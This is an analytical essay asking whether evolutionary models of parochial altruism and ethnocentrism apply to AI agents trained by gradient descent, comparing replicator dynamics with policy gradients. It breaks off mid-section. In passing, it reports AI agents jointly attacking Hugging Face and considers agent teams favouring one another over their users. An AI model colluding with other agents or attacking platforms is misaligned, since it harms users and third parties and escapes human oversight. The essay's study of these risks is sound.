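# How far results on evolved parochialism apply to AI agents trained by gradient descent

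## The inference from human parochialism to AI agents

Parochial altruists help members of their own group at a cost to themselves and are hostile to outsiders. Psychologists, anthropologists and evolutionary biologists study this behaviour in humans. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles named it parochial altruism in 2007, when they published a model in which altruism and war evolve together. Some researchers now ask whether something similar could appear among AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, often alongside other agents. Most of them run on large language models. According to *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), the question matters because coordination greatly increases what agents can achieve. A team of agents that favoured its own members over everyone else would also favour them over its users.

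### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

The term joins two dispositions that can occur separately. A parent who feeds her own children first need not wish the neighbour's children any harm. It helps to write down how heavily an agent's choices weigh the payoffs of others:

$$U = \text{own payoff} + a \times \text{group members' payoffs} + b \times \text{outsiders' payoffs}$$

An agent with a positive *a* will give something up for its group. Parochialism requires only that *a* exceed *b*, so the agent treats members better than outsiders. If *b* is zero, the agent is indifferent to outsiders and harms them whenever that is useful. If *b* is negative, the agent is hostile and counts their losses as a gain. Parochial altruism in the full sense needs a positive *a* and a negative *b*. An outsider is anyone outside the group whom its conduct affects. For a team of AI agents, that includes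 users and bystanders as well as rival teams.

Indifference and hostility often lead to the same act. An agent that takes a resource from an outsider may want the resource, or may want the outsider to go without. We can tell these motives apart when the agent must give something up to harm the outsider and gains nothing else from it, since only a hostile agent might still do so. This test fails where success means beating a rival, because even an indifferent agent then benefits from the rival's loss.

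The weights describe conduct but not its cause. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* raises this problem about the agents that jointly attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Some appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to benefit the group. They may have valued helping other agents for its own sake, but a shared task could produce the same conduct.

### The premises

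Set out as an argument, the inference runs as follows:

1. Competition between groups made humans parochial.
2. Developers also optimize AI agents in groups.
3. Therefore AI agents will become parochial.

A more careful version appears in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of how far language models go along with a majority of AI or human peers. The models favoured AI peers, and the paper identifies human text as the most likely source of this favouritism. It adds that multi-agent training could reinforce the favouritism by rewarding agents for collaborating. This is plausible, because a reward for collaborating raises *a*, the weight on teammates, and if *b* stays the same, parochialism in the weak sense increases. Hostility would also require agents to be rewarded for outsiders' losses.

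The claim about human history is contested. Biologists have argued for decades over whether selection between groups was ever strong enough to spread a trait that leaves its carriers with fewer offspring, and some think selection on individuals and their relatives is enough to explain human altruism. If they are right, human history offers less of a precedent for AI agents.

The claim about AI agents is vague because "in groups" can describe several arrangements, and groups compete in only some of them. A developer might train several agents together on one shared score, let copies of a model play against one another, or train an agent alone and put it into a team only afterwards. It is also unclear what counts as the group. Unlike a human, who is one member of a tribe, one trained model can run as a thousand agents at once, even on both sides of the same contest. *Identity, Incentives, and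 Cooperative Behavior for AI* notes that identity is less sharply delineated for agents. It also places agents truly trained for highly autonomous work among other agents in the potentially near future, so the premise is partly a forecast for the systems that the inference is mostly about.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without the further premise that training acts on agents the way competition acted on humans. Most of the disagreement is about this unstated premise.

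### How selection, culture and training change behaviour

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring survive. Traits that help their carriers reproduce then become more common, so the population can change even if no individual does. The unit of selection is the entity whose differing success determines which traits spread. Biologists have treated genes, individuals and whole groups as units of selection. Parochialism can evolve this way only if it is a heritable disposition, meaning a behavioral tendency that passes to descendants or copies.

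Cultural transmission passes on dispositions through imitation and teaching. A child can pick up a suspicion of strangers from unrelated neighbours and drop it as an adult. Customs can spread quickly through a population without anyone dying.

AI training starts from a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose an objective, a quantity that training should raise or lower. Gradient descent works out for every parameter whether a small increase would improve or worsen the objective, shifts all the parameters a little in the improving direction, and repeats the procedure many times over. (Where the objective is something to raise, such as a reward, the literature speaks of gradient ascent.)

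Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of mostly human-written text. Its parameters can come to encode anything that helps with prediction, including how people write about "us" and "them". In post-training, developers push the model towards the behaviour they want, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring rule returns a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more probable. The model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

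### The replicator equation and the policy gradient

Evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members' reproductive success depends on how others behave, has a standard formula for selection. Let a share $p_i$ of the population play strategy $i$, let $v_i$ be the average payoff of that strategy, and let $\bar v$ be the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes:

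$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)$$

In the replicator equation, strategies that earn more than the average spread and those that earn less decline, in proportion to how common they already are. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, note that the equation also describes large populations in which individuals imitate the fittest, so it covers a simple kind of cultural transmission in addition to genetic inheritance.

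Now take a single learner that chooses among the same strategies. It keeps a score $\theta_i$ for each and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{\theta_i} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, so that a higher score means a more frequent choice. The policy gradient changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)$$

The right-hand sides are identical, and Bouteiller and colleagues draw the parallel explicitly. One can view such a learner as a population of fixed types, each always playing one strategy. Drawing an action from the policy is then the same as drawing an individual from the population.

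But the two equations change different things. Selection moves the shares themselves, while the policy gradient moves the scores behind them. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write out what this does to the probabilities:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i\,(v_i - \bar v) - \sum_j p_j^2\,(v_j - \bar v)\Big)$$

The extra factor $p_i$ slows the growth of rare strategies. If two strategies have payoffs of 1 and 0 and the better one starts at a share of 1%, the replicator equation raises that share at a rate of 0.0099. The policy gradient raises it at about 0.0002, roughly fifty times more slowly. With three strategies, a share can even rise under one rule and fall under the other. If the payoffs are 1, 0.9 and 0 and the starting shares are 1%, 60% and 39%, the best strategy's share rises from the start under the replicator equation. Under the policy gradient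 it falls at first, because the score of the already common runner-up rises much faster.

Certain changes to the learning rule make it match the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues recover the equation by leaving out the part of the gradient that passes through the softmax. A natural gradient, which measures a step by how far it moves the probabilities rather than the scores, gives the same result in this simple setting. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that the update of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method developers have often used in post-training, also takes the replicator form in the limit of continuous time, provided that the learner's estimates of each action's value are correct. All of these results assume a fixed list of behaviours and the same payoffs in learning and evolution.

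When payoffs stay constant, even the plain policy gradient eventually reaches the same outcome as selection. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that mixes several fixed policies, and prove that gradient ascent on the weights eventually drives out every policy whose expected reward is below the best. They also prove that when two policies tie for the best reward and some other policy does worse, the one that started out more common pulls further ahead of the other. Under selection, as modelled by the replicator equation, the ratio between them would stay constant.

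This could matter a good deal for parochialism. If pretraining leaves a model with a strong habit of siding with its own group and a weaker habit of even-handedness, and the post-training tasks include no outsiders, both habits will earn the same reward. The plain gradient would still widen the gap between them. The proof does not establish whether this happens in a full-size network, where habits are not separate components with one weight each.

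The same paper includes an experiment on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,500 transcripts of two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt is labeled A and refuses if it is labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each of them about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labeled A and rewarded only correct answers. After that, the model answered as Alice almost every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B.

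So the reward had selected a character that was already in the model, and Alice's refusals came along with her correct answers. An agent rewarded only for how it works with teammates might likewise acquire whatever conduct towards outsiders happens to go with being a good teammate, whether friendly or not. Barzdukas and colleagues planted their characters deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like this one, so the experiment shows that reward can have this effect but not how often it does.

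Actual training differs from the replicator model in another way. In a population, each strategy has its own carriers, so the spread of one changes how common the others are but not the strategies themselves. A network stores all its behaviours in one set of parameters, so a training step that makes it more helpful to teammates may also make it more or less helpful to strangers.

An ordinary training run also involves no reproduction. Bouteiller and colleagues contrast genetic evolution, which works on non-learning agents through replication and death, with their own simulated learners, which persist and revise their policies. Evolutionary theorists have to explain how altruism survives when a helper leaves fewer offspring than the freeloader next to it. One proposal is that competition between groups makes up for the loss. Copies of one model that train on a shared reward don't face this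 problem. A copy that yields to another loses no descendants, and if the team scores higher, the update strengthens yielding in the parameters that all the copies share. Such a team could learn to cooperate without ever facing a rival group, in which case one reason why altruism and hostility might go together in humans would not apply. Developers do add selection when they keep some trained models and drop others, but that process is separate from gradient descent.

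### Evolution or learning within a lifetime

One objection to the inference is that it picks the wrong human process for comparison. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) develops this objection against a different claim, that AI systems will make a sudden leap in ability because humans once did, but its description of evolution also applies here. Each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, but that learning is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Evolution therefore shapes a learning process without preserving its results.

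Humans are a partial exception, because they pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture changes roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

Gradient descent works directly on the parameters of the system that will later act. AI developers do not run an outer process that starts a learner from scratch, leaves it alone for billions of steps, makes one small adjustment and deletes it. So the closer human counterpart of training is what one person learns within a lifetime. Pope also draws a general rule from his case: if we know the mechanism behind a result of human evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, the evolutionary precedent is no evidence at all.

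Whether findings about human parochialism apply to AI agents depends on why people are parochial. If people are parochial because bands of altruistic fighters wiped out their neighbours and left more children, the findings are irrelevant to most training runs, which contain nothing comparable. The findings could apply if people become parochial because siding with their own group repeatedly benefits them, since a training run can easily reward agents for the same behaviour.

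Defenders of the evolutionary comparison reply that selection and gradient descent are closer relatives than this makes them sound. Both are local optimizers, which improve on what already exists by small steps. In simplified models, random mutation followed by selection moves a genome along the slope of fitness on average, as long as the mutations are very small. The most general statement of the kinship comes from Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*. The Price equation splits the change in the average of a trait into a part that comes from some variants becoming more frequent and a part that comes from the variants themselves changing. From it Frank derives a single form for both processes:

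$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

Here $f$ is the slope of performance with respect to the traits or parameters, $M$ rescales the step, $b$ (not the weight on outsiders above) collects influences such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise. In natural selection, $M$ is the variation and covariation of traits in the population, while in machine learning the designer chooses it. As the members of a population cluster more tightly around their average, the equation for the population approaches the equation for a single set of parameters.

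The mathematics is sound but gives the inference limited support. Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It holds whatever $f$ rewards, so it applies equally to a population evolving hatred of its neighbours and a network learning to sort photographs. The simplified models have a different weakness, which is that they require a fixed fitness function and either a population of one or two individuals or mixing so thorough that no separate lineages form. These assumptions exclude most of what a theory of parochial altruism is about, because in such a theory the payoff of helping depends on what others do, and groups stay at least partly separate. Training a single model on a fixed set of tasks meets neither of these conditions. Training agents with or against one another restores the first, because each agent's reward then depends on the other agents'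 policies.

Lifetime learning seems to be the better comparison for an ordinary training run, while evolution is a reasonable one when someone copies successful agents and discards the others. Parochialism is still a concern under the first comparison, because people learn during their lives whom to count as their own from parents, playmates and stories, and pretraining exposes a model to many such stories.

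*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that natural selection gave organisms internal selectors that steer them towards survival and reproduction, such as the taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Language models have no such drives and take their goals from the user's prompt, so Heylighen concludes that they have no motive of their own to seek dominance or compete for resources. He also holds that they absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn the statistical patterns of human text, and he regards this as mainly good. But those patterns include loyalty to one's side and old grudges as well as fairness, and a model without evolved drives could still reproduce them. Reinforcement learning also applies a pressure that comes from neither the text nor the prompt.

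### Four questions for each case

Two systems can show the same favouritism for different reasons, so observing a bias in an AI agent is not enough to tell whether the findings on human parochialism apply to it. Four questions about how the bias arose are more useful.

1. What does selection act on? It may be a gene, an individual, a group, a whole model, or a behaviour inside one model. Where groups are the unit, a costly act can spread because it helps the group to beat another. Where a gradient adjusts a single policy, an act spreads if it raises that policy's reward, and the fate of other groups comes in only so far as the reward depends on it.

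2. What do descendants or copies inherit? Offspring may receive a fixed strategy, a learner may imitate a successful neighbour, and a network carries its parameters from one update to the next. The answer decides whether helping insiders and harming outsiders can vary independently, and whether a bias persists once the conditions that produced it have gone.

3. What does human text supply? In a simulation that starts from random strategies the answer is nothing, and any bias must come from the set-up. A language model arrives with group loyalties from its reading, so a bias that shows up after multi-agent training may be older than that training. Only a comparison of the same model before and after can separate the two.

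4. Who counts in the objective? An objective can include the outsiders' payoffs, leave them out, or reward their losses. These correspond to a positive, a zero and a negative *b*, and a system that learns its objective well will tend towards the matching conduct whether or not anything in its history resembles human evolution.

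## Choi and Bowles: altruism and war evolving together

The idea that competition between groups made humans parochial owes a great deal to a simulation of prehistoric foragers in Choi and Bowles (2007), *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Altruists make sacrifices that mostly benefit others. People who are hostile to other groups lose chances to trade with them and risk injury. Both should therefore leave fewer children than neighbours who are neither. Choi and Bowles proposed that the two traits could spread together, although neither could spread alone, because hostility leads to wars and altruists help their group win them.

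### Four types of forager

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults. Counting all generations, a group has about 78 people, which could represent a coalition of three foraging bands. Each person carries two genes. One determines whether the person is altruistic, and the other whether the person is parochial or tolerant. Choi and Bowles use "parochial" only for people who are hostile to other groups. Tolerant altruists still make sacrifices only for their home group, so they are parochial in the weak sense, which doesn't require hostility.

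| Type | Pays into the group's public good | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial nonaltruist | no | no | no |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | no | yes | no |

The public good could be shared information or insurance against a bad hunt. Each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. The group gains overall, but the altruist gets back less than 0.001 and would be better off contributing nothing.

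When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant person in the other group. If everyone in the other group is tolerant, the gain is 0.026, more than anyone can receive from the public good. Parochials gain nothing from this contact. So tolerant nonaltruists do best within any group, and selection inside the group works against both altruism and hostility.

### From an encounter to a conquest

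Every generation, each group meets one other group. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups, the chance that the meeting turns hostile is

$$h = 1 - T_1 T_2$$

Two groups that are each 90% tolerant have a 19% chance of a hostile meeting. If tolerance in one of them falls to 50%, the chance rises to 55%, so one group can worsen relations for both.

Only parochial altruists fight, since nonaltruists will not risk their lives for the group and tolerant people are not hostile to the neighbours. Let $D$ be the share of fighters in the stronger group minus the share in the weaker one. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability $D$, because evenly matched groups tend to avoid damaging fights. The stronger group then wins with probability $(1 + D)/2$, and otherwise the war ends in a draw.

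Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying, even if their side wins. In a defeated group, each member who survived the fighting then dies with probability $2.5 \times D$. If the gap $D$ is 0.2, a hostile meeting leads to war one time in five, the stronger side wins 60% of those wars, and a defeat kills half of the losing group's remaining members. If the gap is 0.4 or more, a defeated group dies out. Children of randomly chosen couples from the winning group fill the empty places on both sides.

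Victory improves a fighter's own chances of surviving and having more children, but in the simulations the risk of death far outweighs that benefit. A parochial altruist would expect to have more offspring if he were any other type, even though his group would then be more likely to lose.

The survivors then play the public goods game and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. A child inherits each of the two genes from either parent with equal probability. A parochial altruist and a tolerant nonaltruist therefore have children of all four types equally often, so inheritance does not keep altruism and hostility together. Mutation changes a child's type at random with a probability of 0.5%. Finally, a quarter of each group's new generation moves to a randomly chosen group.

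### Peace and war as stable states

Choi and Bowles (2007) start the simulation described in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* with only tolerant nonaltruists and run it for 50,000 generations. Altruism and hostility first appear by mutation. The population ends up spending most of its time near one of two states.

In the peaceful state, about 15% of people carry the gene for altruism and about 15% carry the gene for hostility. Parochial altruists make up 4% of the population, and 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people carry each gene, two-thirds are parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Chance occasionally pushes the population from one state towards the other, and the switch can then take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

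Each state maintains itself. When most people are tolerant, trade between groups is common and wars are rare, so little offsets the disadvantages of altruism and hostility. When parochial altruists are common, groups with fewer of them tend to lose wars and give up their land. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70% of the population. Above that, groups are more evenly matched and fight less.

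In the warlike state, war kills only 3.6% of the simulated population per generation, less than a third of the figure Bowles had estimated from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The result depends more on how the population is divided. Choi and Bowles found fewer parochial altruists when they made the groups larger or let more people migrate, because both changes make groups more alike. They found more when the defeated suffered heavier losses. Plausible changes to the costs and benefits of the public good made little difference.

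Choi and Bowles had no evidence that genes for altruism or hostility of this kind exist. They concluded only that such genes, if they exist, could have evolved together with war. They added that any conclusions about present-day behaviour must take cultural learning into account, because teaching and socialization can redirect or override human parochialism.

Even within the model, competition between groups does not always lead to parochial altruism, because the same rules can also produce a peaceful state. People who cite the model as a precedent for AI agents should consider both outcomes.

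### How a trait can lose in every group and still spread

The Price equation, which Frank used to compare selection with learning, also has a form for populations divided into groups. Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ carries a trait and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be that person's number of surviving children. Let $Z_g$ be the share of carriers in group $g$ and $W_g$ the average number of children per member. If the groups start out equal in size and children inherit the trait without bias, then

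$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W_g, Z_g) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w_i, z_i)\big]$$

The left side is the change in the overall share of carriers, multiplied by the average number of children. The covariance between groups is positive if groups with more carriers have more children. The last term is the average covariance within groups, which is negative if carriers have fewer children than noncarriers in their group. The trait spreads if the gain between groups exceeds the loss within them, a process called multilevel selection.

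Suppose two groups, North and South, have 100 adults each, with 80 altruistic fighters in North and 20 in South. In peacetime each group leaves 100 children, and in both groups fighters average 0.25 fewer children than nonfighters. If North conquers half of South's places, North leaves 150 children and South leaves 50. The numbers of fighters are then as follows.

| | Parents | Children in peacetime | Children after the conquest |
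|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 114 of 150 |
| South | 20 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 8 of 50 |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 (50%) | 92 of 200 (46%) | 122 of 200 (61%) |

The share of fighters falls from 80% to 76% among North's descendants and from 20% to 16% among South's, whether or not there is a war. After the conquest, though, the overall share of fighters rises from 50% to 61%, because most of the next generation comes from North, where fighters are common. In the equation, the covariance between groups is 0.15 and the average covariance within groups is −0.04, which add up to the increase of 0.11. In peacetime the covariance between groups is zero, because both groups leave the same number of children. Choi and Bowles imposed a similar restriction by fixing group size, so altruistic groups could expand only through conquest.

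Migration can undo this. Suppose people had moved between the groups beforehand until fighters made up 55% of North and 45% of South. The same conquest would then contribute only 0.025 between groups, less than the loss of about 0.062 within them, so fighters would decline.

### Does training meet the conditions?

The simulation needs groups that win or die as units, limited migration, types that children inherit, and gains from defeating rivals. Most training of AI agents doesn't meet all of these conditions.

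Nothing in an ordinary training run corresponds to the death of a group. When a team of copies does badly at a task, the same model goes on to the next task unless the developer adds a separate selection step.

Limited migration matters because it keeps groups different. Copies of one model have no inherited differences, either between teams or within them, so both covariances in the Price equation are zero and all the change comes from the training update. Copies can therefore learn to help one another without a war if they share a reward, but they may learn to free-ride if each is rewarded separately. Separate models trained in separate teams could come to differ as the simulated groups do, but their differences would spread between teams only if someone replaced one team's model with another's.

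Training provides inheritance, and it is more faithful than genetic inheritance because a copied model keeps every parameter. But in the simulation, a child can also inherit altruism without hostility. This makes the result interesting, because only the benefits of war bring the two traits together. In a neural network, however, all behaviours share the same parameters, so altruism and hostility could change together for reasons unrelated to conflict.

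Whether an agent can gain from defeating rivals depends on its task. An agent that fixes software or answers questions usually has no rival whose loss could benefit it. An agent in a competitive game does have such a rival, and gradient descent will make attacks more likely whenever they raise its score. But an agent that learns to attack for this reason is not making the sacrifice that Choi and Bowles set out to explain.

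So Choi and Bowles's mechanism cannot operate in most training runs, even if it operated in human prehistory. Anyone who expects ordinary training to produce parochial agents needs a different explanation.

### Doubts about the evolutionary account

The old dispute over group selection also applies to this model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued in the 1960s that selection between groups is inherently weak, and mathematical models appeared to confirm that it matters only under a narrow range of conditions. Choi and Bowles answered part of this objection by choosing group sizes and migration rates that they considered realistic for the late Pleistocene, which ended about 10,000 years ago.

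Critics have since questioned whether models of this kind explain altruism at all. Fighters may benefit directly from winning, in which case fighting is partly self-interested. De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, give the example of the Turkana of East Africa, who join raids partly for a share of the captured cattle. The models' assumptions about war can also unintentionally make group members closely related. When a few winning couples repopulate a conquered site, many of the new inhabitants are siblings or cousins, so helping the group largely means helping relatives. Choi and Bowles had already addressed the first point by calculating that fighters lose overall. They also noted that mating and migration are random in their model, but this does not rule out relatedness that results from conquest.

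Many of these models also treat war as symmetrical and ignore the strategic difference between attack and defence, a problem Rusch pointed out in *Asymmetries in Altruistic Behavior During Violent Intergroup Conflict* (2013). In the Choi–Bowles simulation, for instance, fighters face the same risk whether they are raiding a camp or protecting their own. In Rusch's extended model, reported in *The Two Sides of Warfare* (2014), altruism evolved more readily for defence than for attack, and some simulations settled into a stable state in which groups tolerated theft by their neighbours. If willingness to die for the group evolved mainly for defence, it is weaker evidence of hostility towards outsiders who pose no threat.

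Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic version of the theory implausible. Böhm and colleagues see more promise in a cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, and they tested several of its assumptions on people today.

### Are altruists more hostile to outsiders?

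There is good evidence that humans often favour their own group and sometimes kill members of others. De Dreu and Triki describe a Bronze Age grave at Wassenaar in the Netherlands that held twelve men, women and children, most likely victims of a raid by a neighbouring group. Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group and punished outsiders more severely than insiders for being ungenerous to one of its members.

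It is less clear that altruism and hostility go together. Böhm and colleagues measured them separately in five studies with 1,121 participants. Each participant divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, which gives an estimate of *a*, the weight they put on group members. They then divided money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves, which shows how *b*, the weight they put on outsiders, compares with *a*.

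More altruistic participants were also less parochial among German students, German football fans and Americans in various rival groups, with correlations between altruism and even-handedness of 0.43 to 0.62. The correlation was practically zero among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia that regularly fights its neighbours. Strong parochialism was rare. In the most common combination across all studies, with 43% of observations, people were generous to others and treated both groups equally.

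Other results fit the theory better. Böhm and colleagues had fans of the rival clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 play a game in which they could help their own side only by harming the other. Fans who were more altruistic spent more on this, and so did fans who were more parochial. Each trait helped predict spending even when the researchers controlled for the other. Parochial altruists may therefore be the people most likely to join a conflict, although the two traits do not usually occur together.

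The theory also predicts that conflict makes people both more altruistic and more hostile. Nyangatom in a border area, where 54% had recently taken part in violent conflict, were more altruistic but no more parochial than those in the interior, where 16% had. Americans were slightly more parochial, but no more altruistic, in the group rivalry they considered most intense than in the mildest one. Böhm and colleagues could not assign people to live through a conflict, so these comparisons do not establish causes, but they do show that one person can treat different outside groups differently, which is impossible in the original model.

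*Parochial reciprocity* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of when people harm outsiders. The main participants in its experiment were 973 supporters of the Democratic Party, and the opposing groups were Republicans. Players in groups of three could keep their money or give it to either of two pools. Each unit given to the peaceful pool paid half a unit to each group member. The other pool paid the same but also took half a unit from each opponent. Harming the opponents therefore cost nothing extra and earned the group no more money.

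Participants who valued their own group more were no more likely to choose harm. Those who expected the opponents to harm their group were more likely to do so, but only when the opponents' choices could have an effect. Columbus and colleagues call this parochial reciprocity, meaning that people retaliate against actual or expected attacks on their group. They also cite several earlier studies in which the people who cooperated most with their own group were more cooperative towards outsiders.

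Groups may have good reasons to restrain unprovoked aggression. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, people were reluctant to live with the fiercest warriors because of the danger of revenge raids. In Choi and Bowles's model, by contrast, a defeated group does not remember who attacked it, and an aggressive group does not get a bad reputation.

This evidence doesn't show that people are impartial, because someone can be more generous to outsiders than his neighbours are and still give more to insiders. The weights *a* and *b* often rise together, and *a* can remain larger. There is fairly strong evidence for parochialism in the weak sense, but poor evidence that altruism brings unprovoked hostility with it.

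### How groups come to tolerate one another

Relations between groups also vary a great deal from place to place. Researchers used economic games and records of friendships and sharing to study two rural Colombian communities where Afrocolombian and indigenous Emberá people live alongside each other. They found that perceived inequality between the groups affected how far people behaved as parochial altruists. A disposition that depends this much on local conditions is hard to attribute to a fixed inherited type.

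Cooperation between groups can also evolve, although it is rare outside humans, bonobos and some ants. Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson (2023), in *The evolution of intergroup cooperation*, modelled a landscape of sites that each hold three groups. Some groups are locals and others are newcomers from far away. Two groups can together drive out the third, which frees space for their offspring. If the attack fails, both attacking groups die. Newcomers are more likely to be the victims because the model gives locals a home advantage.

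When offspring mostly stay near home, neighbouring groups become related. Selection then favours two local groups that leave each other alone and attack a group of newcomers together. It can even favour an attack in which one local group dies and the other benefits. If all three groups are local, and the only benefit of an attack is more space for offspring, selection works against attacking.

This kind of cooperation is limited because the allies cooperate against someone else. It may also undermine itself, because if offspring rarely travel far, newcomers stop arriving and the advantage of having allies disappears. The result also changes if a successful attack lets the survivors have more offspring instead of giving their offspring more space. Attacks are then most beneficial when offspring travel far, because those that stay would compete with their relatives.

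The model still shows that selection need not produce hostility toward all outsiders. Which outsiders a group tolerates depends on who lives nearby, how far offspring travel and what a group gains by winning. Rodrigues and colleagues add that peace between human groups seems to require cultural institutions as well, such as norms against aggression.

### What a weaker precedent means for AI agents

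If the genetic account is wrong, the inference to AI agents loses much of the evidence for its first premise, even if gradient descent closely resembles natural selection. A parallel with AI agents is more plausible under the cultural account, because it explains parochialism by learning, which has closer counterparts in AI training.

The human findings also suggest that agents might harm other agents or people whom they expect to interfere with their team, which is a more specific worry than general hatred of outsiders. To test this, researchers could adapt Columbus and colleagues' design by running the same agents with opponents who can harm the team and with opponents who cannot, while keeping the team's rewards the same. If the agents attack only opponents who can do harm, they are responding to a threat. If they also give up reward to harm powerless opponents, that would be much better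 evidence of hostility.

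## Ethnocentrism in simulations of inheritance and imitation

In Choi and Bowles's model, altruism needed wars to spread. In 2006 Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation without wars, and most of its agents still end up helping only those who share their colour. Hammond and Axelrod called this ethnocentrism, which is parochialism in the weak sense. The agents can refuse to help outsiders but cannot attack them, so the model cannot provide evidence about hostility.

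### The Hammond–Axelrod model

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, so every cell has four neighbours. A cell holds at most one agent, and agents never move. Each agent has a visible group marker, which is one of four colours, and two rules that determine whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of a different colour. This makes four strategies possible.

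| Strategy | Helps own colour | Helps other colours | Average share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | yes | no | 75% |
| Humanitarian | yes | yes | 15% |
| Selfish | no | no | 8% |
| Traitorous | no | yes | 2% |

The grid starts empty, and every cycle has four steps:

1. A new agent with a random colour and random rules appears in a random empty cell.
2. Each agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and decides, neighbour by neighbour, whether to help. Helping lowers its own chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three.
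3. In random order, each agent gets one opportunity to put a copy of itself into an empty neighbouring cell. The copy inherits the colour and both rules, but each of these can mutate, with a probability of 0.5%.
4. Each agent dies with a probability of 10%, which frees its cell.

The shares in the table are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles. Doubling or halving the size of the grid, the number of colours or the cost of helping made little difference.

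In any single encounter, an agent does better by not helping, because helping lowers its chance of reproducing by one percentage point. Helping survives because helpers live near other helpers. An agent surrounded by four helpers of its own colour gains 12 points from their help and loses 4 by helping them, so its chance of reproducing rises from 12% to 20%. In a cluster of selfish agents, everyone stays at 12%, barely above the death rate. Clusters of helpers therefore grow faster and take most of the empty space.

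### Why ethnocentrics overtake humanitarians

This argument applies equally to humanitarians, since they also help their own colour, and for a while they do as well as ethnocentrics. Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev (2009), in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, followed 50 simulated worlds cycle by cycle. In about half of them, humanitarians were dominant for a long period early on. After about 300 cycles, when the population levelled off at just under 1,600 agents, humanitarians declined while ethnocentrics continued to spread.

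While the grid is mostly empty, agents mainly meet members of their own cluster, whom both strategies treat identically. The strategies differ only once clusters of different colours border each other. At such a border, a humanitarian with two neighbours from its own cluster and two ethnocentric neighbours of another colour gains 6 points from its own cluster and loses 4, so its chance of reproducing is 14%. An ethnocentric with two neighbours of its own kind and two humanitarian neighbours of another colour gains 12 points and loses 2, so its chance is 22%. When a cell at the border becomes free, the ethnocentric is more likely to fill it.

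Shultz and colleagues tested this explanation against another, that ethnocentrics are better at holding back free riders. They reran the simulation with some strategies removed. Humanitarians in worlds without ethnocentrics dominated selfish and traitorous agents about as thoroughly as ethnocentrics did in worlds without humanitarians, so holding back free riders can't explain the difference. They also report a correlation of −0.99 between the numbers of ethnocentrics and humanitarians after cycle 300, which did not change when they controlled for selfish agents. This is weaker evidence, because the two largest populations on a full grid will tend to move in opposite directions whatever the reason.

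Two of the three researchers later revised part of the explanation. In a version of the simulation without colours, where ethnocentrics cannot exist, cooperation also declined once the grid filled up, so humanitarians would decline even without ethnocentrics. Ethnocentrics persist because they receive help from humanitarians of other colours and give them none in return.

### Markers work because neighbours are relatives

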